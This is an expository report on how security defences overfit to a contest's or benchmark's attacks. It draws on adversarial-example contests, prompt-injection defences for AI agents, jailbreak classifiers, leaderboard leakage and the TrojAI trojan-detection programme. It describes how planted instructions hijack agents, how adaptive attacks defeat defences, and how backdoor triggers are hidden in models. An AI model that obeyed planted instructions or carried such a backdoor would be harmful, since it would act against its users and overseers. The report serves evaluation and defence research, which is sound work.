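# How defences overfit to a contest's attacks, and how contests can guard against it

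## What a defence contest is and what its score records

A defence contest ranks entrants' defences by how well they withstand a set of attacks. Researchers use the same method outside contests when they test a defence on a benchmark, a published collection of tasks and attacks that anyone can rerun. The benchmark AgentDojo, for example, tests AI agents, which are language models that act for a user through tools such as email. Its attacks are prompt injections, instructions that an outsider plants in material the agent will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a defence called Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. It stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but it failed almost every time when they searched for attacks that would get past it in particular.

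The two tests used the same defence and differed only in their attacks. A contest's score depends just as heavily on its attacks.

### The parts of a contest

Every contest has a defended system and an attacker. In 2017 Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS. The defended system was an image classifier, a program that names what a photograph shows. The attackers were other entrants' programs, which altered photographs slightly to make a classifier name the wrong thing. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules, which illustrate the other parts of a contest.

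The threat model specifies what the attacker is allowed to know and change, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. The goal in one of the two 2017 attack tracks was to cause any wrong label, while the other required a particular wrong label. The organisers capped the change to each pixel at 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on a scale of 255. They picked the cap at random for each batch of images and reduced any larger change to the cap. Attackers did not know which classifiers they would face.

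Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. Repainting a whole image, for example, does not disprove a claim that a defence withstands small changes, and no experiment can disprove a claim too vague to specify what the defence withstands. They also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keeping secret only small things that the defender can easily replace, as cryptographers do with keys. By that standard the 2017 contest was an easier test, because attackers could not see the defences they were attacking.

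A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data, according to the glossary entry *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a contest, it includes only the points that attackers are allowed to use, and the rules usually close off most of the others. The 2017 attackers could change only pixels. An attacker without rules might tamper with the classifier's internal numbers or its training data, both of which Carlini and colleagues list as outside the scope of work on adversarial examples.

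Two contests can share a threat model and an attack surface but differ in their attack distribution, meaning the kinds of attack a contest uses and how often each appears. This difference can change a defence's score substantially. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for agents that browse the web for a user. One defence, DeAction, checks each action the agent proposes against the task the user set. With DeAction, attacks compromised the agent 43.3% of the time on pages that asked it to grant a permission, but at least 74.1% of the time across all pages. DeAction would have scored much better in a contest that used only permission pages.

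Then there is the scoring rule. Many contests and benchmarks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its goal. The 2017 contest scored defences the other way up. The organisers ran every attack on every image, gave the results to every classifier, and awarded a point for each correct label. A defence's score was

correct labels ÷ (number of attacks × number of images)

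so that 1 meant a right answer on every altered image and 0 meant none. This is an average, with every attack counting equally.

Finally, a contest needs to check that the defence has not ruined the system's normal function. A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The 2017 rule partly covered this by giving no points to a classifier that gave no answer or took more than 500 seconds over a batch of 100 images. Other contests have to measure normal performance separately and decide how much weight to give it. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, recommends evaluating robustness and accuracy together, and points out that a new defence which is more robust than an old one but less accurate is not clearly an improvement. Organisers who publish a single ranking make that trade-off for their readers when they choose the scoring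 rule.

### The kinds of entry

Some entries are detectors, which examine something and label it as an attack or as harmless. The largest example in this report comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its entrants wrote software that inspected a finished AI model and judged whether it contained a trojan, or backdoor. A trojan is hidden behaviour that has been planted in a model and appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

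Detectors can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and false alarms are often the harder problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a major issue throughout the programme. A model that consistently mistakes one category for another may contain a trojan or may simply be badly trained, and the two look much alike from outside. The test team therefore tried to make its models as accurate as possible, so that detectors would not earn credit for spotting poor training. A detector's score thus depends on the harmless cases in the test as well as on the attacks. Filters for prompt injection face the same difficulty. Many of the injections that got past filters in the tests by Nasr and colleagues contained nothing obviously harmful, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a good deal of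 ordinary text.

Other entries are models or safeguards that must keep behaving correctly under attack but don't have to flag the attack. These include the 2017 classifiers and defences for agents. A classifier must give the right label, and a defended agent must finish the user's task while ignoring the planted instruction. So *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports measures of the agent's usefulness as well as the attack success rate.

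A defence can easily get credit for robustness that comes from the model it protects. In *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for agents, a fixed attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence in place. Any defence added to that model, even one that did nothing, would have scored almost perfectly against that attack. Organisers can expose this problem by publishing the undefended system's result beside the defended one. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the score is due to the defence.

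Trojan removal also belongs in this group. TrojAI added it in a second phase, which asked entrants to turn a compromised model into one that no longer responded to its trigger. Reese and colleagues write that removal always reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that the owner gets no benefit in return if the model was already clean.

The remaining kind of entry is repaired software. Entrants receive a flawed program and return a patch, a change to the code that is supposed to remove the flaw. The organisers hold a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates the flaw, for example by crashing the program. They feed that input to the patched program and see whether it still crashes. They also need to run the program's ordinary tests, because an entrant could stop the crash by deleting the feature that caused it. The result is a yes or no, which looks firmer than a percentage, but it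 relies on one input to represent every input that might reach the flaw.

### Where the attacks come from

In many contests, including TrojAI, the organisers fix the attacks in advance. Over the life of the programme, TrojAI's test team produced 19,264 AI models, roughly half of them with trojans, and divided them into sets for successive rounds. Entrants received the training models but never the test models. They had to submit their software to NIST, which ran it on its own machines without internet access. The team considered giving entrants the test models but decided against it, because entrants could then have inspected them by hand and the programme's goal was automatic detection.

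Held-out attacks are attacks that defenders do not see before scoring. Organisers may hold out new examples of a kind of attack that defenders already know, or they may hold out an entire kind. The 2017 contest took the milder option with its photographs, releasing 1,000 for development and keeping 5,000 secret for the final. A public benchmark such as AgentDojo holds nothing out, so anyone designing a defence can read its built-in attacks first.

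A fixed set of attacks gives every entrant the same test, and organisers can run it again a year later on new entries. But it contains only attacks the organisers thought of.

Attacks can also come from a contest's entrants. The 2017 contest received 91 attacks that tried to cause any error, 65 that tried to cause a specific one, and 107 defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Kurakin and colleagues thought the main benefit was independence, because the attackers wanted to win and had no stake in any defence looking good. This is an improvement on researchers attacking their own defences. But an attack's score was its average success over all the defences, which encouraged entrants to write attacks that fooled most classifiers fairly often, since breaking a single defence completely added little to the score.

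The most demanding attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs them after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as the core of any evaluation, and recommend working out what attack could defeat the defence and then trying it. In their view, running existing attacks at their default settings does not count, because earlier researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. Adaptive attackers differ in how much they know. Some have the defence's full code and parameters, while those in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* see only how each attempt turned out and revise the next one accordingly. Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of automated search and also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

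Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, because each defence needs its own attackers. They also make entries harder to compare. If every defence faces different attacks, a gap of a few points between two of them may reflect the attackers' effort or skill, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. Organisers therefore have to choose between ranking entries on identical terms and testing each one severely, and most of the contest designs in this report are attempts to do some of both.

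### Why organisers run contests, and what readers take from a winner

Contests are usually held to compare defences on equal terms. NIST observes that results from different papers on defending AI systems are routinely incomparable, because researchers start from different assumptions and use different methods. Testing one's own defence is also slow, and researchers have little incentive to break it. Kurakin and colleagues note that when a defence survives, it is hard to tell whether it works or has just not faced the right attack.

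Governments also have practical reasons. In TrojAI's scenario, a buyer acquires an AI model from an outside supplier and cannot see how the supplier trained it. Many public agencies are in this position. IARPA opened the contest to researchers it had not hired and had NIST post the results on a public leaderboard, so that these researchers could try their methods on the same problem. Reese and colleagues concede that there was less outside participation than they had hoped, though researchers elsewhere used the published models.

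The top-ranked defence in a contest may not be the best one, and it may stop a much smaller share of attacks in use than it did in the contest. In the 2017 contest, the winning defence labelled 95.3% of the altered images correctly. The organisers later calculated a worst-case score for each defence, which was its accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most. The winner's worst-case score was 11.8%, while the highest was 53.6%, from the defence in 24th place.

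Both figures can be true because the score is an average over many attacks. The winner's published point total implies that 145 attacks counted towards the final, so each carried less than 1% of the weight. An attack that beat the winner on 88% of images took only about 0.6 of a percentage point off the winner's score. The average measures how well a defence does when it meets every attack equally often. But a real attacker who finds an attack that works will keep using it, and a defender who expects this would probably have done better with the entry in 24th place.

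Kurakin and colleagues called a contest a "useful intermediate form of evaluation", less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much better than a researcher's test of their own defence. That seems right, but even the worst-case score covers only the attacks that contestants entered. A defence may score highly because it is strong, but it may also do so through over-fitting or over-specialisation. An over-fitted defence has fitted the particular examples in the test and handles fresh examples of the same attacks worse. An over-specialised defence has fitted the kinds of attack used in one contest and handles other kinds worse.

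## Fitting the test sample and fitting the attack distribution

Organisers can detect over-fitting by testing a defence on new examples of the kinds of attack used to build it. This test will miss over-specialisation, because the defence is fitted to those kinds of attack. To detect over-specialisation, organisers need to test the defence on kinds of attack that were not used to build it.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, ran both tests on one body of data. They pooled nine public collections containing 43,523 prompts, a little over half of them jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model break its safety rules. They first shuffled the prompts and tested on a random 15%. LightGBM, a lightweight classifier that works mostly from word frequencies, came within one percentage point of a fine-tuned language model. They then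 trained on four of the collections and tested on the other five. Every lightweight classifier scored below 0.43 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct and has a maximum of 1. Because 97% of the prompts in this second test were attacks, scores this low mean that the classifiers missed most of them. The classifiers labelled 72% of the new attacks harmless with high confidence, because they gave almost no weight to words absent from their training data.

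The low-compute classifiers had passed a fair test for over-fitting. In a contest that used only the random split, they would have appeared nearly equal to the best defence available.

### The average and the worst case

A contest score is usually an average over the attack distribution. Suppose that attacks of kind *i* make up a share *pᵢ* of the contest, and that the defence stops a share *sᵢ* of them. With *m* kinds of attack, the score is

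p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₘsₘ

A claim that a system is secure concerns a different quantity:

the smallest *s* among all the attacks that the threat model allows

The second expression leaves out the shares *p*, since the attacker sets them, and it covers attacks that nobody brought to the contest. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to show that every attack that might work fails. (A stricter version, which a later section takes up, picks the strongest attack separately for each input.)

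The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose a contest uses five families of attack in equal numbers, but its threat model also allows a sixth that the organisers left out. Defence A stops 99% of attacks from each of the first five families but only 20% from the sixth. Defence B stops 90% from every family.

| | Contest score (five families) | Score with all six families equally common | Score when the attacker chooses |
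|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 99% | 85.8% | 20% |
| Defence B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A wins the contest by nine points. If the sixth family makes up a share *q* of the attacks in use, A stops (99 − 79*q*)% of them, while B still stops 90%. B is therefore the better defence once the sixth family exceeds about 11.4% of attacks. Someone who expected that share to stay at 5% would be right to choose A, which would then stop about 95% of attacks. But the share will stay there only while attackers ignore which attacks work. An attacker who is free to choose will use only the sixth family, which gets past A 80% of the time, compared with 10% for B.

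Running a longer contest of the same kind would not help, because even a million fresh attacks from the five families would only confirm A's 99% more precisely.

### What a clean record proves

A defence that stops every attack in a contest may still fail against some later ones. If its true breach rate is *p*, the chance that it stops all of *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 1,000 attacks with no breach, the upper limit on the breach rate is therefore about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a defence with a higher rate would have suffered at least one breach in at least 95% of such contests. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 0.46%. To lower the 95% limit to 0.01%, organisers would need about 30,000 attacks with no breach.

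Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such trials, warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. In a contest, thoroughness means the attackers' skill and effort, and the 0.3% figure accounts for neither.

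The calculation also requires independent trials. Contests often produce many attacks by rewording a few. If the 1,000 attacks are 50 near-copies of each of 20 originals, and the copies always succeed or fail together, the contest has run only 20 independent trials. The limit on the breach rate is then about 14%.

The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the attacks. Suppose that one family makes up 0.1% of that distribution and always succeeds, while all other attacks fail. A random sample of 1,000 attacks has a 37% chance of containing no member of the family, so the defence will often record no breaches. The limit is still correct, since the average breach rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that family will succeed every time. If the family is missing from the distribution, no number of trials will reveal it.

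### How repeated submissions leak a test set

These calculations assume that entrants finalised the defence without any information from the test. Many contests break that assumption by running a public leaderboard, where entrants submit a defence, see its score on hidden data, revise it and submit again.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, begin with the harmless case, in which entrants fix all their submissions before anyone looks at the hidden data. With *k* submissions and *n* independent test examples, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

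2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 4,000 test examples, a single submission's score is within about 2.1 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 submissions at once, the margin is about 3.6 points. The number of submissions has little effect because the margin depends on it only through a logarithm.

The bound no longer applies when entrants use one score to design the next submission, because each score carries information about the hidden answers. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, typically reported scores to five decimal places. At that precision, an entrant who changes one answer out of 4,000 can see the score move by 0.00025 and learn whether the change was right. Entrants can also overfit without meaning to, since someone who tries many small changes and keeps those that raise the score will keep some that help only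 on the test examples.

Blum and Hardt simulated an entrant with no skill to find out how bad the leak could become. The hidden answers were 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard score. The entrant submitted random guesses, then combined the ones that happened to score well into a final entry. This entry scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000 labels. Blum and Hardt also proved that this method can make the error of an ordinary leaderboard grow in proportion to √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large. When submissions are fixed in advance, going from 100 to 10,000 widens the margin by only about a quarter.

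A contest for defences can leak information about its hidden attacks in the same way if it repeatedly scores entries on the same set. IARPA checked TrojAI for this, as the next section describes.

### The Ladder algorithm

Kaggle's main protections were a limit on how often entrants could submit and a second hidden set, which it used only for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt wanted the public leaderboard itself to stay accurate. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with losses, such as the share of wrong answers, so lower numbers are better. It runs as follows:

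1. Choose a step size η, and set the best published loss to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its loss on the hidden data.
3. If this loss is lower than the best published loss by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it, and record it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

An entrant whose submission is slightly better or slightly worse than the last one sees the same number in both cases, and so cannot build on small accidents of the test set. The restriction is severe. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.01 the published figure can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. This limits the number of different histories that an entrant could see, and hence the number of submissions that those histories could lead to. Blum and Hardt counted the possibilities and applied the bound for fixed submissions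 to all of them at once. With a suitable step size, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even when entrants fix their submissions in advance.

The guarantee covers only the best result so far, while an ordinary leaderboard tries to give every submission an accurate score. The guarantee is also loose at the size of real contests. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test examples, the expression comes to about 0.16, or 16 percentage points, before any constant factor. In the simulation, the Ladder's error was much smaller, staying within the range that luck alone would produce among that many random guesses.

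Organisers may not know what step size to choose, so Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets its own. It publishes a new loss only if the improvement exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences between the new submission and the previous best. They call this test a rule of thumb because entrants react to earlier scores, which undermines the statistical theory behind it. They then ran the Ladder on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs. Its ranking differed from Kaggle's in only a few of the top ten places, and the differences were not statistically significant.

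One weakness is that an entrant can open several accounts and collect a separate stream of scores through each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the algorithm for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that organisers don't have to trust that each team has a single account.

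### How much over-fitting real competitions show

Blum and Hardt showed how an entrant could deliberately exploit a leaderboard. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured how much ordinary entrants had overfitted in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides a competition's test set into a public and a private part, usually at random, and releases all the examples without their answers. Entrants see only their public scores during the competition, and their private scores decide the final ranking. If entrants have fitted the public part, their scores on the private part should be lower, and the difference estimates the overfitting.

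Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across all submissions and then among the top 10%, where they expected the most over-fitting. For competitions scored by accuracy, they also calculated how large the differences would be by chance alone. They found little over-fitting. Results varied more among the best submissions, but the possible effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. They could identify another cause in most of the competitions with large gaps. Some had tiny test sets, including one with 400 public and 100 private examples, and in others the organisers had not divided the data at random.

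More recent experiments also show that the effect is real but usually small. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of training settings and picked the best one twice, once by test-set score and once by score on separate validation data. Picking by the test set inflated the reported accuracy on every benchmark. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the two methods gave equal accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. Rankings of models barely changed when every model was tuned the same way. The search drew settings at random, so it is a milder test of overfitting than a contest in which entrants study each score before trying again. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports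 no overtuning, the corresponding fault in automated searches for settings, in about 60% of the searches it covers.

Blum and Hardt's explanation for such results is that people who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria, because a submission can then be the best in many different senses. For a fixed number of criteria, the amount of test data needed grows with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log *k*, the amount needed grows with √*k*. For 32,768 submissions, log *k* is about 10 and √*k* is 181.

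Allouah and Duchi also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 random combinations of two existing models. They counted a "false winner" when the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. This happened in 48.5% of trials on average when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when the attacker saw the score on each task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. Defence contests still have reason to be careful, because breakdowns by kind of attack, false-alarm rates and measures of usefulness give entrants the same kind of detailed feedback. Readers need these results to spot a defence like A in the example above, but publishing them after every submission gives entrants more to fit.

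### Why the reassurance stops at new kinds of attack

The Kaggle study measured only over-fitting. Its public and private examples normally came from the same pool, and Roelofs and colleagues excluded losses caused by a change in the data. Defence A would score 99% on both the public and private parts in the same comparison, so its gap would be zero.

Some of the study's exceptions are more informative about defences than its main result. In a competition on decoding brain recordings, the organisers split the test data by person, so the public and private parts came from different people, and scores on the two parts differed substantially. Roelofs and colleagues concluded from several such cases that changes in the data may be a more pressing problem than reuse of test sets. Attackers have a reason to cause such changes, which happen by accident in most applications.

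Researchers working on image classifiers had raised this problem before the Kaggle study. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, objected that most defences had been tried only against small pixel changes, and tested defences on a wider set of attacks, four of them new. The defences were not very robust to attacks left out of their training. Dai and Mahloujifar (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, later asked when training against one threat model should protect against a stronger, unknown one. They bounded the loss of robustness in terms of how far attacks can shift the features a model extracts from its input. Training a model to keep that shift small improved its results on unforeseen attacks. Robustness can therefore carry over to some extent, but a good score on familiar attacks does not show that it has.

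Tests of language-model safeguards have found large drops too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares safeguards' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from published collections with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate safeguard on the published prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new ones. This drop is far too large to be explained by the small number of new prompts, but its cause is uncertain. The published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in their context. The safeguard may therefore have fitted the published prompts themselves or only their style, and this comparison cannot show which.

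Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measures the two effects separately. He assembled 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and trained classifiers to tell the two apart from a language model's internal activity. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random attack as more dangerous than a random harmless prompt. A classifier using activity from Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.997 on fresh prompts from its training datasets, so overfitting to the training prompts was negligible. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on the held-out datasets than on the ordinary test.

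Some failures were much larger than these averages show. InjecAgent is a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools. When it was held out, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one using Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The two models had scored almost the same on the ordinary test, 0.996 and 0.998.

Part of the reason may be how researchers build such collections. Six of the datasets in Fomin's main comparison contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source of a prompt. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that mixed attacks with harmless text, and removing the source-specific features he had identified made almost no difference.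 None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

A held-out dataset may contain familiar kinds of attack from an unfamiliar source, so Fomin's test does not isolate how well classifiers handle new kinds of attack. Nobody designed the test's attacks to beat the classifiers, and Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap may still be vulnerable to an attacker who tries to evade it.

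## Trojan-detection contests: detectors that fit one round's attacks

IARPA's TrojAI programme allows a more direct test than Fomin's held-out datasets of how detectors handle new kinds of attack. Its organisers made the trojans, changed them between rounds and kept the submitted detectors, so they could run a detector built for one round on the models from another.

A trojan's trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would cause errors that users notice. IARPA's official *TrojAI* programme page gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The model would still pass ordinary tests, so a detector has to find some trace of the trojan without knowing about the patch.

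### How TrojAI ran its rounds

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and from April 2024 some used large language models.

For the early image rounds, the test team pasted a traffic sign onto a street scene, added a trigger such as a red polygon, and trained the model to give a wrong label when the trigger was present. A trigger might work on every type of sign or on only one, or only in a certain colour or position. It might also be a filter that tinted the whole picture, and one model could contain up to four triggers. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they studied for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they were able to analyse about 300. Even a large contest therefore samples only a tiny fraction of the models its organisers'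 method could produce.

Most rounds had three sets of models. In February 2021, the organisers released 1,007 models for training and kept back 288 for testing and another 288 as a holdout set. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. NIST ran each detector offline on the test set, then published the score and sent the team its logs.

Reese and colleagues used the holdout set, for which teams received no scores, to check for the leaderboard leak that Blum and Hardt analysed.

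The scoring rule also affected what teams built. Detectors had to give the probability that a model contained a trojan, and TrojAI at first ranked them by cross-entropy. For each model, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. A detector that answers 50% every time scores about 0.69, and a team "beat" an early round by scoring below 0.345. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Giving 99.9% to the wrong answer scores 6.9, while giving it 90% scores 2.3. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting them, which improved their scores but not their detectors' ability to tell trojaned models from clean ones.

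In the August 2020 round, one team's detector had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than answering 50% for every model, but its AUC, the measure Fomin used, was 0.71, which is better than guessing. TrojAI later made AUC its main measure because AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

### What weight analysis can learn from a round

Weight analysis looks for traces of a trojan in a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Several teams used versions of the following method:

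1. For each layer of the model, calculate summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
2. Do this for all the round's training models, and train a classifier to separate the trojaned ones from the clean ones.
3. Calculate the same figures for a new model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a trojan.

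The method is fast because it doesn't run the model. But it learns about trojans only from the training models, so it can learn any feature that happened to separate trojaned models from clean ones in that round.

A detector that applied a simple linear classifier to models' weights performed very differently in TrojAI's two object-detection rounds. Its AUC was 0.96 in the 2022 round but 0.52, about the same as guessing, in the February 2023 round, where the best detector reached 0.93. According to a team led from Purdue University, the earlier round favoured this kind of classifier because it used only two model designs and one dataset, while the later round used several of each. The team had a rival method, but its explanation fits the scores.

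Whether a detection technique helps can also depend on how the organisers produced their models, so a result from one contest may not hold in another. The order of the units inside a neural network is arbitrary, and two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their units in a different order. A detector that compares their weights position by position then compares unrelated numbers. One remedy is to sort the weights first. The linear detector's developers tried this on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, and AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 on one group of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on one group of traffic-sign classifiers. On models from an image round of TrojAI, a separate contest, sorting lowered AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another.

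Some detectors also used a reference model, a clean version of the model under inspection. If an attacker has fine-tuned a public model to add a trojan, subtracting the original weights from the new ones leaves only what the attacker changed. Reese and colleagues write that detection was much easier when the test team had fine-tuned many models from one source. The team therefore trained models from scratch where it could, but this was too expensive for language models.

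A real defender may not have the original model to use as a reference. Someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known public model can usually get the original, but someone who buys a model from a supplier that trained it privately cannot. The reference model helped the linear detector, but the detector did not depend on it. Without the reference, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in the 2022 object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a language round. In the other four rounds, it changed by 0.03 or less.

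Weight analysis can sometimes detect trojans with unfamiliar triggers. The same developers trained small clothing classifiers with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. After they sorted the weights, a detector trained on one trigger reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on the other. The experiment was small, and little changed besides the trigger.

### What trigger inversion assumes

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. For an image classifier, it works roughly as follows:

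1. Take some clean images and pick a label that an attacker might want the model to give.
2. Add a trial pattern to the images. Use the model's gradients, which show how each small change to the pattern would affect the output, to adjust the pattern until the model gives the chosen label.
3. Keep the pattern as small as possible, and record its size and how often it works.
4. Repeat this for other labels. A very small pattern that nearly always works suggests a trojan.

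This needs far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. It also gives better evidence, because an analyst can test the recovered pattern on the model.

Trigger inversion depends less on labelled training models, though some versions still used them. One of these, TopoTrigger, passed the colour and shape of each recovered pattern to a trained classifier, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models. The larger risk is that the search assumes a certain kind of trigger. Most versions looked for a compact patch, but some triggers were filters that tinted the whole image.

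Time limits encouraged teams to assume more about the attacks. In the 2022 object-detection round, a detector had ten minutes for each model, while existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's detector, ODSCAN, finished in a few minutes because it searched only the most promising combinations of objects and labels, and only for polygon-shaped patches. It scored 0.951 in that round and 0.926 in the more varied one that followed, where it came first. The team argued that attackers can easily stick a patch on a physical object but cannot easily alter a whole scene. That is a good reason to search for patches, but it does not explain why they should be polygons, the shape TrojAI's test team used.

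False alarms also varied between rounds. An ordinary classifier can have "natural" triggers, small patterns that change its answer although nobody planted them. The Purdue team found many in the August 2020 round, whose models had not been trained on images altered to fool them (adversarial training). A detector tuned to such models may have the wrong threshold for adversarially trained ones.

### Running detectors on other rounds

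The test team measured over-specialisation by running detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on models from each other's rounds. It could not do this for most rounds, since a detector built for images does not work on a text classifier. Reese and colleagues published the results as heat maps and described the main patterns in words. The table covers the three teams whose results their report discusses in most detail. Many other entries performed poorly even in their own round.

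| Detectors built for | Team | On August 2020 models | On December 2020 models | On February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Slight carry-over | Poor |
| August 2020 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Slight carry-over | Slight carry-over |
| December 2020 | ARM-UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| December 2020 | TrinitySRITrojAI | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
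| December 2020 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for several entries | Good | No entry did well |
| February 2021 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Not good | Not good | Good |
| February 2021 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for some entries | Fairly good for some entries | Good |

Reese and colleagues conclude that some teams' detectors became more general with each round, and count this as a success for the programme. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers entries support their conclusion. The team's August detectors worked well only on August models, while some of its February detectors worked to some degree on models from all three rounds.

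But the improvement was all on earlier rounds. By February 2021, teams already had the training models from August and December, so a February detector that did well on August models was handling attacks its developers could have studied. Detectors faced new attacks only when tested on models from a later round, and there the three teams' August and December detectors were slightly effective at best. The best December detector would have given a buyer poor protection against February's trojans.

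The heat maps do not show why the detectors failed. The models in successive rounds could differ in their triggers, their designs and how the test team had trained them, and any of these differences might have made a detector fail. To find the cause, the team would have had to change one factor at a time.

### Over-fitting to the training and test sets

The team also ran detectors from the February 2021 round on that round's training, test and holdout models. If a detector had overfitted to the training models, it would do much better on them than on the test and holdout models. If its developers had tuned it to the leaderboard, it would do better on the test models than on the holdout models.

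The first kind of over-fitting was easy to find. The first Perspecta-PurdueRutgers entry did poorly on all three sets of models. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it beat the round. TrinitySRITrojAI's last entry shows the same pattern of worse training results and better test and holdout results. Either team would have rejected its better detector if it had looked only at training results.

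Test results were not significantly better than holdout results, so repeated submissions do not seem to have leaked much about the test set. This agrees with what Roelofs and colleagues found on Kaggle. Limiting submissions and keeping the test models on NIST's machines probably helped.

A small leak could still have gone unnoticed. If a detector classifies 90% of models correctly and each set has 288 models, its accuracy on the two sets could easily differ by up to five percentage points by chance. TrojAI's charts used cross-entropy instead of accuracy, but the small number of models limits their precision in the same way. Reese and colleagues also discuss charts for only three groups of entries, all from one round.

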